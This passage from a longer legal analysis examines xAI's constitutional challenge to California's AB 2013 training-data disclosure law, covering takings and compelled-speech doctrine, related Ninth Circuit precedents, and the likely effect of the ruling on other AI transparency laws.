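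xAI can also dispute whether selling a chatbot is the kind of benefit that a state may attach such conditions to. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a federal program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year. The government replied that they could grow something else or sell their grapes for juice or wine. The Court rejected this and distinguished raisins from hazardous pesticides. A chatbot is hard to place between the two. It can do more harm than a raisin, but developers did not need anything like a pesticide registration to offer one in California in 2023.

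AB 2013 also lacks the case-by-case review that made Oregon's law easier to defend. Oregon's agency considers each secret before publishing it, while California requires the same summary from every covered developer, whether or not a particular disclosure would do any good. But Oregon's law demands much more sensitive information than AB 2013, including profits and manufacturing costs. A court could reasonably decide that a state needs fewer safeguards when the information it demands is less sensitive.

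Finally, xAI's takings claim is as-applied, so it avoids PhRMA's biggest problem. But an as-applied claim depends on particular facts, and Judge Bernal found those facts missing.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Stolfi* in October 2025, and PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review it in February 2026. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* because Sean O'Day replaced Andrew Stolfi as the defendant. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists two questions, one about free speech and the other about whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable investment-backed expectations in their trade secrets.

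PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* argues that the Ninth Circuit has invented an exception to the Takings Clause. It relies on *Horne* for the principle that selling a lawful product is not a favor from the government. It also claims that the Ninth Circuit is in conflict with other appeals courts, which can persuade the justices to take a case. In *Reilly*, the First Circuit rejected Massachusetts's argument that permission to sell cigarettes was a benefit worth the loss of a trade secret. The Federal Circuit treats heavy regulation as only one consideration among several.

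The petition also argues that drug makers have no real choice about whether Oregon's law applies to them. The law covers any manufacturer whose drug someone sells in the state, so a company that supplies national wholesalers cannot easily avoid it. This argument would help most AI companies less, because a developer that runs its own chatbot can try to block users in California. A developer of an open-weight model has less control over where the model is used, since anyone with a copy can pass it on.

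PhRMA somewhat overstates its loss, because the Ninth Circuit wrote that manufacturers' expectations may vary with the secret and the public interest involved, which is hard to reconcile with a categorical rule. But PhRMA has reason to worry about the comparison with Monsanto after 1978, because on that reasoning a state could defeat many claims just by announcing its disclosure rule in advance.

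The parties to *xAI v. Bonta* have taken opposite sides in the Oregon case too. Bonta's office, joined by other states, filed a brief supporting Oregon in the Ninth Circuit. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supports the drug makers. A ruling for PhRMA on the takings question would help xAI by removing one of California's best precedents. A ruling limited to highly regulated industries might help less, because xAI can already argue that AI was not one of them.

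On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, on drug companies' challenge to an Oregon drug pricing law (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). Morgan (2026), of the Washington Legal Foundation, writes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court makes about a dozen such requests a year, out of thousands of petitions. He reads this one as a sign that the justices are considering the case. The request does not mean that they have agreed to hear it.

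As of early December 2026, the Solicitor General does not appear to have filed a brief, and the Court does not appear to have acted on the petition since June. In the meantime, *Stolfi* binds the three Ninth Circuit judges who heard xAI's appeal in November.

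## The free-speech objection

xAI's property claim fails if its summary gives away no secret. Its First Amendment claim doesn't depend on secrets. Even a summary of facts that everybody already knows is speech that California has ordered xAI to publish, and the First Amendment also protects people who would rather keep quiet. This is also the claim with the most at stake for other AI laws.

### Why a required disclosure counts as speech

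In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. Later decisions extended this protection against compelled speech from beliefs to facts, and xAI relies on several of them in its January 2026 motion. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity. The Court struck the rule down, even though donors could have used the figure, because making people say something they otherwise wouldn't say changes the content of their speech.

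Laws that dictate the content of speech normally face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test to pass. If courts applied it to every required disclosure, requirements for nutrition labels and lists of drug side effects could be struck down. To avoid this, courts give less protection to commercial speech, meaning speech about products and transactions, and use two easier tests for laws that regulate it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, reduce the dispute to whether a required disclosure is commercial speech and, if so, which of the two easier tests applies. The answers largely decide the case, because AB 2013 would probably fail strict scrutiny and pass the easiest test.

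### AB 2013 under each test

Under strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Preventing the sexual abuse of children is a compelling interest, but none of the twelve required disclosures concerns abuse images. Helping people choose a chatbot may not be a compelling interest. A challenger could also suggest less restrictive methods, such as rewarding developers that disclose voluntarily or paying outsiders to test their models. California could reply that voluntary disclosure has not worked, since most companies declined to cooperate with the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2025. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify applying the law to every hobbyist or requiring all twelve disclosures.

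The *Central Hudson* test comes from a 1980 case about a New York rule that stopped electric utilities from encouraging people to use more power. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no broader than necessary. Whether AB 2013 would pass is uncertain, partly because meeting one of the last two requirements can make the other harder to meet. If answers as broad as "publicly available Internet data" are enough, the law is hardly excessive but tells readers very little. Requiring named sources would tell readers more but make the law harder to defend as no broader than necessary.

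Some items are also easier to justify under this test than others. A buyer can use the collection period to judge how out of date a model might be, but the date a developer first used a dataset is of little use to her.

In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state can compel factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial speech if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unjustified or unduly burdensome. AB 2013 would probably pass because it requires developers to disclose sources, sizes and dates, and they can answer briefly in their own words.

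Judges disagree about how broadly *Zauderer* applies. Some would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements, the only setting where the Supreme Court has clearly applied it. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view. The Ninth Circuit rejected that view in 2019 when it upheld a Berkeley rule that made shops warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets.

### xAI's case for strict scrutiny

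xAI starts with the definition of commercial speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California, cites the company's opening appeal brief page by page. On its account, xAI argues that commercial speech is only speech that does no more than propose a transaction. An advertisement for a Grok subscription does that, but a note about when xAI crawled the web offers nobody anything. xAI adds that it has no economic motive to publish its summary and would prefer not to.

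If the summaries are not commercial speech, strict scrutiny applies almost automatically, because AB 2013 prescribes their topics. xAI also argues that the law discriminates by viewpoint, which courts treat as an especially bad kind of content rule. In its motion, xAI cites the exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems. In xAI's view, California has decided that training data is important enough to keep secret for a military model but not for a creative-writing model.

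This part of the case is weak, as Sokhansanj concluded in January. The exemptions depend on what a system does, not on its developer's viewpoint. Whatever their opinions, a developer of security software is exempt and a developer of creative-writing software must publish the disclosure.

xAI's argument about bias has more to it. The motion quotes a Senate staff analysis of August 2024, according to which disclosure helps "identify and mitigate biases" in AI systems. The same document contains a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI reasons that a model draws its conclusions from its datasets, so a state that pressures developers over biased data is indirectly trying to change what models say. It cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

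xAI also has an argument for the *Central Hudson* test, in case it loses on strict scrutiny. It says that customers judge a model by how well it works, and that test results help them more than information about inputs. xAI already publishes model cards for that purpose. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company told the Ninth Circuit that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had asserted in the lower court, and that it isn't enough.

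In 1996, a federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont rule requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had not claimed that the milk was unsafe, only that the public wanted to know, and the court found that consumer curiosity alone did not justify the labels. AB 2013 resembles Vermont's rule if people are merely curious about what is in the training data. The comparison is weaker if the data affects how well a model works, because Vermont did not claim that the hormone affected the quality of the milk.

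### The ingredient label and other replies

In its appeal brief, California treats the summaries as factual product disclosures. According to Popular AI, the state argues that they help people compare systems and identify possible sources of a model's biases or limitations. Mentioning bias is slightly risky for California because it gives xAI another line to quote in its viewpoint argument.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology disputes xAI's definition of commercial speech. xAI quotes a 2001 Supreme Court decision as having "defined" commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The group points out that the Court wrote "usually defined". It also argues that the narrow definition grew out of cases about advertisements, which companies choose to publish, and fits poorly when a state orders a company to speak.

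It mainly compares the disclosure to an ingredient label. A label on a jar of sauce doesn't propose a sale, and the manufacturer might well prefer to omit the saturated fat content. Courts nevertheless treat such labels as commercial speech because they give buyers facts about a product. They treat the alcohol content on a bottle and the country of origin on a steak the same way. If a company's reluctance made a disclosure noncommercial, hardly any required disclosure would be commercial, since states seldom need to require what companies would publish anyway.

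The group also points out that xAI's lawyer compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the February hearing. xAI could accept the comparison and still object that a summary is much less useful than an ingredient label. That objection is relevant to whether AB 2013 passes a test for commercial speech, not to whether the summaries are commercial speech.

The group replies that "bias" has a technical meaning. A traffic prediction program trained only on weekday commutes will be wrong about Sundays, and a medical imaging model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. One can call either dataset biased without taking a political position. This reply works well for those examples but less well for a chatbot that discusses elections, where people disagree about what unbiased data would look like.

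The brief claims further state interests in public health, child safety and privacy. Privacy is the most convincing, because two of the twelve items concern it. The brief also cites 3,440 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation found, and it suggests that the public should know whether developers trained chatbots on data associated with suicidal thoughts. Both are serious concerns, but a developer could answer all twelve items fully without revealing anything about either.

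xAI's claim that output tests are enough has drawn a reply from the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the researchers who joined its brief. MLex quotes them as writing that certain problems "cannot be reliably assessed from model outputs alone". Their examples include copyrighted material, unrepresentative data, and a mismatch between the subjects a model learned and the work a customer wants from it. A customer can find some mismatches by testing the model on her own tasks. She is much less likely to discover whether its data included private records, since a model may have learned from a record without ever repeating it.

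xAI repeats in its reply brief that even partial disclosure would help its rivals. xAI might lose business as a result, but the burden that matters under *Zauderer* is a burden on speech. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology notes that xAI has not identified anything it would stop saying because of AB 2013, and that the company can add its own commentary to the summary.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, also sides with California. One of its legal fellows argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems should not also decide what the public learns about them.

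No outside group appears to have filed a brief for xAI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed similar challenges in two of the cases discussed below.

### How Judge Bernal ruled

Bernal's March 2026 order rejected strict scrutiny. In the extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy, he reasoned that the Ninth Circuit has allowed compelled disclosures that don't propose a transaction, as long as they inform the parties to an actual or potential one. AB 2013 does this by helping people decide whether to use Grok or a competing model. For example, a person might want to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data in order to judge its reliability.

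Bernal was not persuaded by the argument about bias either. He noted that the phrase about data "riddled" with biases came from the California Labor Federation, not from a legislator or the statute. That is a fair reply to one of xAI's two quotations, but the other, about identifying and mitigating biases, is the committee staff's own description of what disclosure would achieve, and supporters of the law quote it too. Bernal's better point is that the statute neither requires disclosures about bias nor lets anyone censor a model. Some customers may use a summary to avoid models they consider politically slanted, and he thought they were entitled to do so.

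He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, so he chose *Central Hudson*. (The order attributes the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, which must be a slip, because xAI wants to narrow that test.) His choice was more cautious than Ninth Circuit precedent required, given the Berkeley decision.

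Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal doubted that a summary would be useless to every consumer. But he accepted that curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, and that xAI might eventually prove the law broader than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

This reasoning gives xAI a serious argument on appeal about the burden of proof. xAI had to show that it would probably win. But in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), a challenge to a federal law on sexual material online, the Supreme Court held that if the government must justify a speech law at trial, the challenger is likely to prevail unless the government can also justify it at the preliminary stage. Bernal wrote that California must establish the fit between AB 2013 and its purpose, but he then found the information insufficient and ruled for California.

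xAI's appeal brief makes a similar complaint, in MLex's summary, by accusing him of speculating that the state might someday find a justification. The Ninth Circuit could agree and still uphold his decision, either by finding the existing record good enough or by applying *Zauderer*.

If the case returns to Bernal, new evidence could change his mind. xAI could show a few hundred potential subscribers the summaries for two models, then test whether the summaries changed their choices or helped them predict which model would do better on their own tasks. California could call hospital purchasing managers to testify that they had rejected a product because of its training data. The state could also present evidence about artists and people whose personal details developers have collected, since Bernal left room for it to prove interests beyond "transparency for its own sake".

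### Three Ninth Circuit decisions

The judges hearing the appeal must follow three recent Ninth Circuit decisions unless a larger panel of that court or the Supreme Court overrules those decisions. All three concern laws that required companies to report on their business.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is the most helpful case for xAI. X Corp., which Musk also owned, challenged AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. On September 4, 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that X Corp. was likely to win its challenge to the reporting provisions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief supporting the company.

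The panel accepted that a platform's existing rules may be commercial speech, but it objected to making a company reveal its opinions about those rules and its reasons for them. In a passage quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges wrote that a platform's view of when a post about election fraud becomes misinformation is protected speech, and that putting that view in a policy doesn't make it commercial. Otherwise, they reasoned, almost any disclosure by a business about its activities would count as commercial, "no matter how political in nature".

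*Stolfi*, the 2025 decision on Oregon's drug-price reports, reached the opposite result. The majority held that speech outside the usual definition of commercial speech can still qualify if it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Drug makers had to report economic facts about particular products, which served buyers and had no expressive meaning of their own. The reports also had to give reasons for price increases, so a requirement to explain a decision does not by itself lead to strict scrutiny. xAI argues that *Stolfi* differs because drug makers reported to an agency, while AB 2013 requires publication. The distinction seems thin, since Oregon's agency then publishes whatever is not a trade secret.

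The third decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came on November 9, 2026, nine days before xAI's argument. It concerned two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report three "scopes" of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions by others, such as its suppliers and the people who use its products. SB 261 would make companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue report the financial risks they face from climate change.

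A divided panel let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead. The majority, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), said the reports contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and that no company has to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* and didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied. They credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under this kind of mandatory reporting.

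The majority found Scope 3 reporting likely unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the data belongs to third parties, so companies would have to collect it from suppliers or rely on industry averages. Neither would be accurate enough to justify the requirement. SB 261 failed because it requires companies to predict matters such as future legislation and reputational harm, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

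| Required report | Kind of speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation of hate speech, racism and similar content (*X Corp.*) | Noncommercial | Likely unconstitutional |
| Costs, profits and reasons for drug price increases (*Stolfi*) | Commercial | Upheld |
| A company's own emissions and purchased energy (*Sanchez*) | Commercial | Likely constitutional |
| Emissions by suppliers, customers and others (*Sanchez*) | Noncommercial | Likely unconstitutional |
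| Climate risks and strategy (*Sanchez*) | Noncommercial | Likely unconstitutional |

*Sanchez* mostly helps California, especially on what counts as a substantial interest. The panel counted lower emissions as one, although cleaner air benefits many people who will never invest in the reporting companies. By the same logic, if a court classifies the summaries as commercial speech, California could defend them on the ground that they benefit illustrators, including those who never subscribe to Grok.

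But the judges in *Sanchez* rejected a third interest, preventing misleading environmental claims, because the record didn't support it. California has no study of AB 2013 comparable to the ones on emissions. The decision may also change, since WilmerHale thought further review was likely.

### Which side of the line the twelve items fall on

The three decisions protect a company from having to state opinions on contested subjects, make predictions or account for what others do. They let a state require facts about the company's own product or operations if those facts matter to somebody doing business with it. Most of AB 2013's requirements are of this permitted kind.

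| Item | Closest comparison | Side of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 10 and 11: data points, collection period, first use | A company's own emissions | Commercial |
| 6 and 12: purchases and licenses, synthetic data | A company's own emissions | Commercial |
| 7 and 8: personal and aggregate consumer information | A company's own emissions | Commercial |
| 1: sources or owners | Its own emissions for sources, and perhaps suppliers' emissions for owners | Commercial, less securely for owners |
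| 4: types of data points | A platform's existing rules | Commercial |
| 5: copyright, trademark and patent | Its own emissions, with a legal judgment added | Probably commercial |
| 2: how the data serves the system's purpose | Reasons for a drug price increase | Probably commercial |
| 9: cleaning and its purpose | Reasons for a price increase, or reasons for moderating content | Depends on what the developer removed |

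Item 1 slightly resembles Scope 3, because other people made most of the data. However, the developer is describing its own data collection, and it usually knows where it got the data. Owners are harder to identify, especially for a dataset that someone else scraped, but the item lets a developer name sources instead.

Item 5 touches on a heated argument about AI and copyright. But a developer that answers yes doesn't admit to infringement, because the data may be licensed or its use may be fair. The *Sanchez* majority made a similar point when it observed that companies could report their emissions without accepting blame.

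According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI concentrates on items 2 and 9, the two about purposes. This is sensible, since the decision in *X Corp.* depended partly on a company's reasons. The group replies that why developers clean data and what their systems are for are not controversial questions. Most answers to them are uncontroversial too. For example, when the invented company Saltbox says why it removed duplicate pages, it is explaining an engineering choice.

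The answer is less obvious if a developer removes pages that it considers racist or extremist. Explaining the purpose of the removal could then mean explaining what it thinks racism is, which seems much closer to the disclosure at issue in *X Corp.* But AB 587 required companies to address specific controversial categories, whereas AB 2013 names none. A developer could presumably write that it removed harmful material to make the model safer. *X Corp.* would probably bar the attorney general from demanding the developer's definition of "harmful".

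A court that objected to items 2 and 9 could leave the other ten in place. In *Sanchez*, the panel dealt with Scope 3 separately and sent the case back for the district court to decide whether the rest of SB 253 could stand without it. The words about purpose would be easy to remove from AB 2013, and the summaries would lose little, because the published answers to item 2 are among the least informative.

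AB 2013 also covers free products, such as an image generator that a student gives away. Commercial speech requires at least a potential transaction, so the student could argue that her training data summary is ordinary speech because nobody is buying anything from her. xAI is poorly placed to make this argument because it sells subscriptions, but the student might win even if xAI loses.

### The argument on November 18

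At the hearing, Judge Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. The *X Corp.* panel raised the same worry when it warned that nearly everything a business does could become a subject for compelled speech. That worry is harder to answer for AB 2013 than for SB 253, because AB 2013's list of topics is open-ended.

California can identify limits on what a state may compel companies to disclose. An order for xAI to publish its employees' political donations would fall outside commercial speech because the donations aren't information about Grok. An order to explain why Grok answers questions about abortion as it does would concern the product but compel opinions on a contested subject, as AB 587 did. An order to list every web page in the training data would require plain facts about the product, but it might fail *Central Hudson* as broader than necessary or *Zauderer*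 as too burdensome. The twelve items AB 2013 requires are milder than any of these.

The judge's question suggests that the panel may look for a way to uphold or strike down AB 2013 without deciding what a state may demand from every other business, but one question is poor evidence of how a judge will vote.

### What the ruling could do to other AI laws

xAI's challenge is the first of its kind to an AI transparency law, so the result matters to other states and Congress. Whitmer and Rashkovich warn that a win for xAI on free-speech grounds would serve as a guide for challenging California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and information about how they assess and reduce risks, and the RAISE Act has similar requirements.

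The broadest ruling for xAI would hold that a required disclosure is commercial speech only if it proposes a transaction. Nearly every AI transparency law would then face strict scrutiny, and Sokhansanj notes that the same logic would extend to financial, environmental and health disclosures. But a three-judge panel can hardly adopt that rule, because *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* both treated reports that proposed no transaction as commercial speech. The rule would probably have to come from the Supreme Court, where *Stolfi* is already pending.

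A narrower win for xAI could rest on the thin record, or on items 2 and 9. Either would give legislatures reason to collect evidence before they pass a disclosure law and to ask for facts instead of reasons, but it would also encourage more lawsuits. Rashkovich, who worked on the brief for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, said in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that repeated requests for injunctions could switch such laws off and on unpredictably while models keep improving. He still expected the courts to lean toward California.

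If California wins under *Central Hudson*, AB 2013 survives for now, but the state would have to prove that each new law works. A win under *Zauderer* would protect other factual disclosure requirements more firmly. Neither ruling would fully protect SB 53, because some of the disclosures it requires look more like the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit has just rejected than like Scope 1 emissions figures. For example, an estimate of whether a model could help somebody build a weapon is a prediction, and people disagree sharply about such predictions.

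SB 53's defenders can reasonably reply that the estimate concerns the developer's own product, while SB 261 asked companies about the climate, future laws and their reputations. They can also reply that a safety framework describes what a developer already does, and the *X Corp.* court suggested that existing policies can be commercial speech. A court could therefore uphold the duty to publish a framework but strike down a duty to publish risk assessments. *Sanchez* may matter more for SB 53 than anything the judges decide about xAI.

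Outside the western states, the Ninth Circuit's opinion would be influential but not binding. New York's federal courts are bound by the Second Circuit, which held in 2025 that a state does not create a controversy by requiring a business to give factual information about the terms of its services. A court hearing a challenge to the RAISE Act would start with that decision, while an appeal over the Illinois law would go to the Seventh Circuit.

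Legislators don't have to wait for these courts to rule. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to ask for facts, tie those facts to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. AB 2013 already follows most of this advice. California could follow the rest by deleting the two references to purpose and the words "but not limited to". Those deletions would also give the state's lawyers a better answer to Judge Forrest.
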